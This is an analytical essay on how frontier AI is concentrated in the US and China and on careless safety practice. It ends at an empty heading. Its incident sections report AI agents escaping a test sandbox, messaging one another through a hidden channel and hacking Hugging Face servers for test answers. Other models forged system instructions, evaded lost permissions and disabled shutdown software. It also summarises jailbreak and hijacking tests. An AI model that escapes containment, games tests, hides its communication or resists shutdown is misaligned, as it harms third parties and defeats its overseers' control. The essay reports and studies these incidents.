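# The concentration of AI capability in the United States and China, and the global spread of careless practice

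## The two leading AI powers and the worry about careless practice

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models, own most of the specialized chips on which large AI systems run, and receive most of the investment in the field. Everyone else mostly buys, rents or downloads the results. If a leading company or government takes too few precautions, people in countries that had no part in the decision may suffer for it. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, an essay on the countries caught between the two powers, expect criminal misuse, job losses and military uses of AI to reach nations "irrespective of whether they host leading AI labs."

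A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists of weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. A developer can either keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, which makes it a closed model, or publish them, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify.

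Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, measures it by counting the AI chips at work in data centers, weighted by how powerful each chip is. The usual unit is one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025.

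A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help or acting harmfully. Developers train some models to refuse certain requests, and they also add safeguards to the service around a model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI. Even a model that does refuse offers limited protection once its weights are public, because users can remove its safeguards. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) weighs this drawback against the benefits of openness.

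### The worry as an argument

The worry is roughly that the United States and China lead in AI, one of them will be careless, and the rest of the world will suffer the consequences. This combines five claims that need different evidence.

1. **Concentration.** Two blocs, one around the United States and one around China, hold most of the world's frontier AI capability.
2. **Carelessness.** At least one leading actor is careless in some respect: it takes less precaution than the expected harm to everyone affected would justify, without intending the harm.
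3. **Spread.** Careless practices reach other countries, because people there use the leaders' products, compete with the leaders or copy them.
4. **Missing consensus.** No shared standard, accepted by both powers in terms precise enough to check, stops the spread.
5. **Coordination.** An agreement between the two, perhaps with others, could stop or slow it.

The first four premises, if true, mean that the world is exposed. Only the fifth implies that an agreement could help, and a person could accept the other four and still think that neither side would keep its word. The second premise is deliberately modest. A single company with one bad habit would be enough to make it true, so it is not an accusation against any country as a whole.

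The first premise can fail in two directions. If capability had spread across a dozen countries, an understanding between Washington and Beijing would leave most of the field untouched. If one country held nearly all of it, there would be nobody to coordinate with, and the problem would be one of domestic regulation. So the figures have to show a large joint share and also a real second place. (Whether two leaders are more dangerous than many is a separate matter.)

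### Computing power and the figure of 90 percent

Winter-Levy and Leicht open their essay with a widely repeated figure, saying that the United States and China "command 90 percent of global computing power," but they give no source. Two counts that measure different things can each produce a figure of that size.

The more likely origin is a dataset from 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public records to compile data on about 500 large AI installations, then added up the theoretical peak speed of their chips by country. The United States had about 75 percent of the total and China 15, for a combined 90 percent. Tracing the essay's figure to this dataset is an inference, but a fairly safe one. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), where Winter-Levy is a fellow, puts "almost three-quarters"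 of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025, the same date that Epoch AI, which maintained the dataset, gave for its country shares.

The round number rests on incomplete data. Pilz and colleagues estimated that their data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, though they believed the distribution among countries was broadly representative. Information on Chinese systems is scarce, and the Federal Reserve (2026), drawing on Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. Epoch AI has since retired the dataset, according to a notice on its *GPU Clusters*.

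The other 90 percent figure comes from University of Oxford researchers, who used the customer websites of nine leading cloud providers to map where each one rents out AI chips. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, reports their finding that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives the counts as 87 hubs for American firms, 39 for Chinese firms and six for European firms. These figures count sites, so they don't measure how much computing power the companies have. A hub with a thousand chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand, and clusters that companies keep for their own use are left out.

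In October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate of where AI chips have ended up since 2022, based on customs records and data on domestic chip production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of the computing power at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself. The joint share is therefore about 82 percent, which is probably a better figure than the 90 percent some still cite. The American share of new computing power has risen. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces the estimates, puts it at 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips by number but under 10 percent of the power, because its chips are weaker.

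Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains that its count of who owns the chips excludes these. Including them would add about three percentage points to China's share of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide, or eight at the top of the range, and China would remain a distant second.

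These shares show where chips are or who bought them, not who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats the existence, ownership and use of chips as separate questions. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But the five best-equipped frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of it, with OpenAI alone using perhaps 10 to 15 percent. Much of the rest served cloud customers, ran smaller models or selected content for social media feeds. A country's share of compute is therefore only a rough guide to its share of frontier AI.

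A narrower measure, training compute, fits the premise better. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated compute used to train the models in Epoch AI's database of notable ones, splitting multinational projects evenly among the countries involved. The United States and China account for nearly all of it. The measure covers only models with a published or estimated training figure, so it may miss some work elsewhere, but it suggests that the two countries dominate frontier model development more completely than they dominate chips in general.

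### Models, money and researchers

China looks much closer to the United States when models are counted. American organizations released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 30, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), an account of Stanford University's yearly survey of the field. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts the previous year's count at 40 to 15, with three for all of Europe. Deciding which models are notable is a matter of editorial judgment, and the count gives a minor notable model the same weight as the best in the world. Still, very few of the notable models come from other countries.

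The gap between the United States and China looks widest in private AI investment, which in 2025 reached $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. But Beijing and local governments also invest through "guidance funds," government-run vehicles that take stakes in companies the state wants to encourage, and databases of private capital do not record them. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) cites an estimate that these funds invested $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023, and warns that the private figures therefore probably understate Chinese spending.

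Even if all $184 billion from those 24 years had been spent in 2025 alone, the Chinese total would be $196 billion, still well short of the American private figure. The comparison also leaves out American public spending, which came to about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The ratio is much smaller for capital investment by large established companies. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the biggest American cloud and internet companies would invest $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts $102 billion. That ratio, about seven and a half to one, is close to the ratio for computing power and is a better guide to the distance between the two countries than 23 to 1.

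The evidence on researchers is the weakest. Winter-Levy and Leicht say that the two countries employ 70 percent of the world's top machine learning researchers, again without a source. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that China trains close to half of top-tier researchers while the United States attracts the most talented, so counting by place of study and by place of work would rank the two differently. Published work offers a partial check. *US China AI gap hits near zero, Stanford report shows*, in The News International, cites Stanford figures showing that American institutions contributed to 46 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024 and Chinese ones to 41. Together that is at most 87 papers, since some may have authors in both countries. Across all AI research, though, the two drew only a third of citations, 20.6 percent for China and 12.6 percent for the United States. This suggests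 that many people elsewhere do AI research but rarely produce the most influential work. The American position also depends on researchers from abroad, and The Next Web reports from the same survey that the flow of AI scholars moving to the United States has dropped 89 percent since 2017.

### How far apart the two countries' models are

Chinese models are not far behind American ones, even if China has only about a tenth of the world's compute. Published estimates of the gap range from almost nothing to most of a year.

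The smallest figure is Stanford's 2.7 percent. It comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the leading American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 and the leading Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, scored 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the lower score. That percentage means very little, because Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, in which only differences carry information and the zero point is arbitrary. Adding a thousand points to every score would change no ranking or prediction, but it would reduce the 2.7 percent to 1.6. On the chess scale, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 56 times in 100. The lead is real but small, and it reflects what people like in a chat. The 2.7 percent also cannot be compared with the gap of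 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points that news reports give for May 2023, because those figures came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions.

Other estimates measure the lag in time, by taking a model's score on a test and looking up when the leading models first reached it. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes how Sebastian Raschka, a research engineer, does this for open-weight models on one fixed index of benchmark results. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, which is where the commonly quoted "three months" comes from. The lag had been 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro was released. It grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops, so any single figure depends partly on when it is measured.

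The gap is wider for hacking skills. Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the frontier on cybersecurity in October 2026, compared with an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index that spring. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested slightly older Chinese models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found them 4 to 7 months behind, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

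Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, deliberately or not, and a model that has seen similar questions in training will look better than it is. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out in the summer of 2026, the blogger thezvi likewise judged in *On Kimi K3* that it had excellent benchmark scores but was somewhat weaker in practice, and around six months behind overall.

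The comparisons also use different groups of models. Stanford compares the best American model with the best Chinese one, while Raschka, Epoch AI and AISI compare open-weight models with closed ones. These divisions overlap, since the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, but they are not the same. Amazon's Ergo is American and open-weight, and by Raschka's method it trails by 175 days, further than its Chinese rival. Chinese firms also keep some of their strongest models closed. The lag of open-weight models is therefore at most a rough substitute for the lag between countries.

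A country's AI capability also depends on more than how good its best models are. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, put the lag at 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that models can complete. But Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* points out that this figure holds for models running on large hosted systems. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The American advantage in compute matters again here, because serving a good model to hundreds of millions of people takes far more hardware than training it.

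The lag is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. By the Institute for Progress's calculation, which Heffernan summarizes, a sixteenfold advantage in training compute should by itself yield a lead of about 13 months. The American think tank estimates that Chinese laboratories recover roughly half of that through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which leaves a lead of about six and a half months. Others doubt that distillation explains so much. In The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, the researcher Michiel Bakker says distillation alone cannot explain Kimi K3's results. The chip analyst Dylan Patel credits a small and very talented team, and adds that Chinese companies can easily rent chips outside China. These explanations are compatible, and nobody has measured well how much each contributes. The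 answer affects how durable China's second place is, because laboratories that keep up through distillation can do so only as long as they have access to the outputs of the models they copy.

The figures support the first premise, though the two countries are unevenly matched. The United States is far ahead of China in hardware and money. Their best models are closer in capability, somewhere between three and ten months apart, and no third country is near them. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls the contest "fundamentally a two-country race," which seems right on capability.

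### What belongs to a bloc

The premise refers to blocs because a list of two countries leaves too much out. A bloc is a leading country together with the firms, suppliers and allies that depend on it for AI. It is looser than a single actor, since nobody commands it, its companies compete, and its governments quarrel. Winter-Levy and Leicht recall, for example, that a technology deal between the United States and Britain reportedly stalled in December 2025 over food safety standards. Some cases fit the definition less easily than others, mostly because AI can be built in one country, controlled from another and used in a third.

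Google DeepMind, one of the leading frontier laboratories, has its headquarters in London, but its American parent owns the machines it uses and decides how much computing power it gets. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and DeepMind probably uses a little under half of that. DeepMind therefore belongs to the American bloc, and Britain has a smaller share of frontier AI capability than of the people who work on it.

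Mistral, the French developer, is harder to classify. Its founders and managers answer to no American owner, and they decide for themselves what to release and with which safeguards. For the French government, the company's purpose is to provide a fallback if access to foreign AI ends. But Mistral depends on the American bloc for hardware, because the United States controls the supply chains for the advanced chips that European data centers need. This matters little for the first premise, since Winter-Levy and Leicht judge Mistral's models less capable than American and Chinese frontier systems and see no sign of the gap narrowing.

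The United States and its chip suppliers depend on each other. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the advanced wafers for the leading AI chip designers in the data behind Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, and does much of the packaging that joins their chips to memory. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that every advanced chip factory needs, and the United States could not quickly build its own. These firms could slow a whole bloc down, which no customer of OpenAI could do, but they have no say in how a model behaves once the chips are running. They belong to the American bloc, and Washington has tried to bind such partners to it through Pax Silica, an initiative that offers access to American technology in exchange for contributions to the chip supply chain.

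In October 2025, Brian Chesky, chief executive of the American company Airbnb, said it was "relying a lot" on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese firm Alibaba, because it was fast, cheap and good enough. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* reports this, and also reports that other organizations are reluctant to use Chinese models for reasons of branding or compliance. Using Qwen does not place Airbnb in the Chinese bloc, because a company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines can keep using them without the developer's permission and add its own safeguards. But Alibaba chose the training data and decided what the model would refuse, and the downloaded model reflects those choices. In this case a Chinese firm built the model, an American firm controls the running system, and the users could be anywhere.

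The same confusion affects data centers. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* (the title means "AI compute sovereignty"), distinguish between where compute is located, the nationality of the companies that own it, and the origin of the chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data center projects outside the United States, finds that American companies operate 48 percent of them by investment value. A government that hosts one of these centers may find that American law still reaches the operator. The share of chips on American soil therefore understates American control, and the share on Chinese soil understates Chinese use, because Chinese laboratories also rent chips abroad.

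Research ties also cross these lines. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examined nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 to find which countries worked together, and cited one another, more than their output would predict. The United States and China have drifted apart since the 2000s and become two poles. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and further from China, while France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the chips behind the American lead, moved closer to China in research and further from the United States, so anyone listing the members of either bloc would have to specify which kind of tie they were using.

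## What counts as a careless practice, and where it is found

### The negligence test

The best-known legal test of how much precaution is enough comes from an accident in New York harbor. In January 1944 a barge broke loose, hit a tanker and sank with a cargo of US government flour. The man whose job was to watch the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand asked whether the owner should have kept someone aboard, and weighed the burden of the precaution (B) against the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). If B is less than P times L, an owner who skips the precaution is negligent.

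Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P is better defined as the amount by which a precaution lowers the probability of harm. A developer then has a duty to take every precaution that costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Skipping such a precaution without intending the harm is careless.

Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on testing a model before release, and the test would cut the chance of a $5 billion worldwide loss by one percentage point. The test would prevent $50 million in expected losses, five times what it costs. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own systems, the test would save it only $5 million in expectation, so it skips the test. Its managers meant no harm and calculated correctly, but their decision leaves the world $40 million worse off in expectation.

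This developer would pay for the test only if it bore more than a fifth of the loss. AI companies could easily bear less than that, because victims abroad may have no court to turn to, attacks can be hard to trace to the model that assisted them, and no company can pay out more than it is worth. Similarly, a government that counts only the harm to its own residents would require the test only if they stood to suffer more than a fifth of the damage. Such a government could serve its voters faithfully and still be careless toward people in other countries.

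Nobody knows P or L precisely for a frontier model, which limits the formula's usefulness, but it still helps with cheap precautions. The $10 million test is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of the $5 billion loss by just 0.2 percentage points. If a company has already run the test and publishing the results would cost $100,000, publication only needs to lower that chance by 0.002 points, and one can think it worthwhile without knowing much about the risk.

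Following common practice is no defense either. In an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held a tugboat owner responsible for not fitting radios that could have picked up storm warnings, even though many other tugs had none. A whole industry can take too little care, and the frontier AI industry is so young that its habits are weak evidence of what is reasonable.

### Malice, bad luck and honest disagreement

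Carelessness is distinct from malice, but one incident can involve both, as when a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital and the developer had left out a cheap filter that would have stopped the attack. Ruling out malice therefore doesn't settle whether anyone was careless. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes him and adds that the incident will probably still raise questions about liability.

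An accident is bad luck if the developer had already taken every precaution that was worth its cost. Suppose a second test would cut the risk in the example by another percentage point but cost $200 million. A developer that skips it and then has an accident has been unlucky, since the test would have reduced the expected loss by only $50 million. A developer's accident record therefore can't prove whether it was careless. If it was negligent to leave the barge unattended on the day it sank, it was just as negligent on any similar day when the ropes held.

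Honest disagreement is the hardest case to tell apart from carelessness, because reasonable people can put very different numbers on P. Someone who thinks the $10 million test would lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points should reject it, since it would prevent just $5 million of expected loss. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, publicly reasoned in roughly this way in a November 2025 report, according to a summary in the newsletter AI Safety in China. It ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology, and gave loss of human control over advanced AI a medium-to-low priority because the harm, though very great, is unlikely in the near term. A developer that agreed with CAICT could neglect that risk in good faith.

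People disagree in a similar way about releasing open weights. An essay in Tech Policy Press infers from Beijing's tolerance of recent open releases, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. It says China gains from having its technology in workflows around the world, and perhaps gains some goodwill. Under Hand's test, the benefits to users everywhere would count, and they may be large. National prestige would count for much less, because much of what one country gains in standing another loses. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight policy, finds no common standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

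One way to tell carelessness from disagreement about risk is to ask whether the developer has tested for the danger. A company that tests, finds little and explains its reasoning may be wrong, but it isn't being careless. A company that has never tested has no good grounds for a low estimate, and testing is often the easy precaution it skipped. If a company sets a danger threshold and then ignores it, it can't attribute its conduct to disagreement, because it is acting against its own estimate.

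### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison of company practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and five of the nine companies also answered a questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0.

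| Company | Owner's country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | D |
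| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

No company did better than a C+ overall. The three failing grades went to xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (European). The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one letter grade, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is twice that. A customer would learn more about a developer's precautions by looking up the developer than by knowing its country of origin.

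A fair objection to the index is that it rewards disclosure. A company that tests thoroughly but discloses nothing will score like one that doesn't test, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Some indicators are only loosely related to precaution. Companies get credit for endorsing a 2025 statement against the development of superintelligence, and for answering the institute's own questionnaire, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer.

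The column on current harms is a partial check, because it depends more on outside safety tests and on what has gone wrong in use. Z.ai and Alibaba come within one step of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in that column, and comfortably beat Meta. In risk assessment, where the reviewers relied on what companies publish about their own testing, Z.ai and Alibaba both get an F. So a good part of the reason the Chinese companies score low overall is probably that they publish little. But Anthropic is at the top in both columns and Mistral is at or near the bottom, so the index probably measures more than how much companies disclose.

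The index provides stronger evidence where the missing document is itself the precaution. A safety framework states which capabilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have published none. The five American companies have, but the reviewers found serious gaps in their frameworks, in addition to the pause pledges that several companies have weakened. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. Meta doesn't disclose its thresholds. xAI has no procedure connecting a breach of a threshold to the decision to release a model, which is hard to defend as honest disagreement because the company chose the thresholds itself.

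### Development and internal use

A developer can be careless long before the public sees a model. During development, it may fail to find out what the model can do, or train it in a poorly isolated environment. Its staff may then use a powerful model internally that nobody outside the organization has examined.

None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the Future of Life Institute examined. A human uplift trial is a controlled experiment in which some people attempt a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with a model's help and others without, to measure directly how much the model adds to what a person could do anyway. These trials are slow and expensive, so they may not be worth the cost for a weak model, but that excuse becomes less convincing as models improve. The reviewers also found that hardly any company gets an independent review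 of its safety evaluations.

Outsiders know even less about internal use. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside testing relates to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use." The other companies may do better or worse.

The most serious known accident at a leading laboratory happened at this stage. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, mainly an unreleased one, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on these models escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to test problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data without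 being directed to by a human.

OpenAI first called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The phrase suggests bad luck, which is harder to believe after OpenAI's fuller account, published in August. The agents had been leaving one another messages through an unauthorized channel since May 12, and in late May an internal team noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant the messages were. Their staff fixed part of the problem, and the tests resumed.

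Relaying the May warning would have taken almost no effort, and delaying the tests until someone understood it would have set research back some weeks. By Hand's test that looks careless, even allowing for hindsight. Leaving the agents no acceptable way to give up also looks careless. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 test problems, and these accounted for 93 percent of the problems that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI lists the lack of a way to give up among the causes, and providing one seems easy. The reduced safeguards are easier to defend. OpenAI can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to do it, and it needs to know that before deciding how to protect a public release. But when a model has fewer safeguards, safety depends more on containing it.

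This lapse alone makes the second premise true. It also shows the limits of the index's grades. OpenAI had the second-best overall score, and the Future of Life Institute ranked it first in risk assessment, the activity in which the accident happened. The institute collected evidence until June 3, three weeks after the first unauthorized message, but public documents could not have revealed a problem that OpenAI's own security leaders did not yet understand.

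Chinese developers have trouble with the same behavior. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reviews the technical papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all report agents that used network access to look for answers outside the test. DeepSeek's model reached the code-sharing site GitHub by another route after losing permission to access it, tried to forge system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot says Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training. None of the papers describes a break-in at another company. This may mean that Chinese laboratories isolate their agents better, that their models are somewhat less capable, or that the papers omit such incidents.

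### Release

Releases are easier to study than internal use because outsiders can test the product. The United States government does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It tested for hijacking, in which an AI agent follows instructions that someone has hidden in a document or email, and for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent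 for the American models.

Those models are now more than a year old, and CAISI's results for a newer Chinese model are mixed. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which was probably the strongest open-weight model when Z.ai released it that June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. Attacks tailored to it did work, though CAISI needed more attempts than with other open-weight models and fewer than with closed American ones. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

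GLM-5.2 also never refused on the ten longer tasks in CAISI's study that involved building working attacks on software, just as in SaferAI's hacking tests. Unlike the study's 30 hacking requests, these tasks did not state a malicious purpose. Defenders also build attacks to find out whether a weakness is real, so a developer could reasonably decide that its model should help when nobody has expressed a bad motive, and the results on these tasks are less worrying than the biology results.

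CAISI is hardly neutral, since it works for one of the two rival governments. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI also counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives, which matters to readers but has little to do with hacking or biological weapons.

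The setup of the GLM-5.2 tests also favored the American models. CAISI tested those models with the filters their developers add to the public service, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without added filters. Z.ai's own service might have done better. The test is still a fair measure of what a user gets by downloading GLM-5.2, and it may even be generous to the model, since CAISI left in place refusals that a user could remove.

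The best reason to take CAISI's findings seriously is that Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses. CAICT, a think tank under a Chinese ministry, has no obvious motive to make Chinese models look bad. In 2025 it tested 15 open coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek, and rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable." AI Safety in China reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and that 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models turned away fewer than 40 percent of advanced prompt attacks and resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes only 53.7 percent of the time.

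ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that most of CAICT's results are anonymous. In one case, the rate of harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model rose by 200 percent under attack, but CAICT did not name the model. Customers can't use anonymous results to avoid a risky product, and its developer suffers no embarrassment. CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests in the summer of 2026 and said it would publicize the results.

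Independent Chinese testing is also growing. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of a new DeepSeek model without funding or special access from the company. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model behaved better than earlier versions in several tests. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of trials. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 percent. The model also often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, so it could behave worse in ordinary use.

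American companies have released products with weak safeguards too. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports that its Grok model had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale and that people had used it to undress others in images. The harm was serious and foreseeable, and image filters are a familiar technology, so it is hard to see how xAI could have justified going without effective ones.

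### What Chinese developers publish, and who is responsible

Outsiders usually test a model after its release, when downloaded weights can't be taken back. Users therefore depend on what the developer found before release, and Chinese developers publish little about this. Concordia AI, a Chinese research group, found that only five of the country's ten leading developers had reported safety results with any release over the past year, a figure cited in *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a Bloomberg column in The Korea Times. Even a developer that published one result with one model would count among the five.

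The record looks worse when counted by release. The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm could match published safety results to 31 of the models, and only nine had results by launch day. The 3.6% figure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it gives minor and outdated models the same weight as flagships. SemiAnalysis also offers no comparable figure for American companies. Its more telling finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three main dangers: hacking, biology and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models.

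Companies may be testing in private. If so, the precaution they are skipping is publishing the results, which would be a small burden. Publication lets users choose a safer model and other researchers catch mistakes. A company could leave out the few results that might help an attacker.

Chinese developers could reply that safety is the regulator's job. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations at China's main AI conference, found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and not as a research priority of their own. In principle, there is nothing wrong with this if the regulations are strict and well designed. The Future of Life Institute tried to account for this difference in approach by giving its reviewers a description of Chinese regulation, though one reviewer still called complete deference to government guidance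 "complete passivity."

The defense works only for risks that the regulator covers. Asia Society reports that Chinese authorities concentrate on information security and politically sensitive content, and much less on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The company leaves those last two risks to the regulator, which has mostly not addressed them. American companies cannot use the same defense, because federal rules leave them largely to regulate themselves. Some of them have voluntary practices, which they are free to abandon.

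Several people who spoke to Asia Society made a different argument, that American limits on chip sales leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. In Hand's terms this raises B, because a chip running a test can't also train or serve a model. The laboratories also have less money. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, so the $10 million test in the earlier example would have taken almost a tenth of that. Some expensive tests may therefore be reasonable for OpenAI but harder for Z.ai to afford. But Hand's test compares B with the loss to everyone, not with the company's budget, and a shortage of chips doesn't explain why a company doesn't disclose results it already has.

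Some of this is changing. In September and October 2026, AI Safety in China reported on a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance. In May of that year, Concordia AI, which monitors models from both countries, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

### Response to incidents

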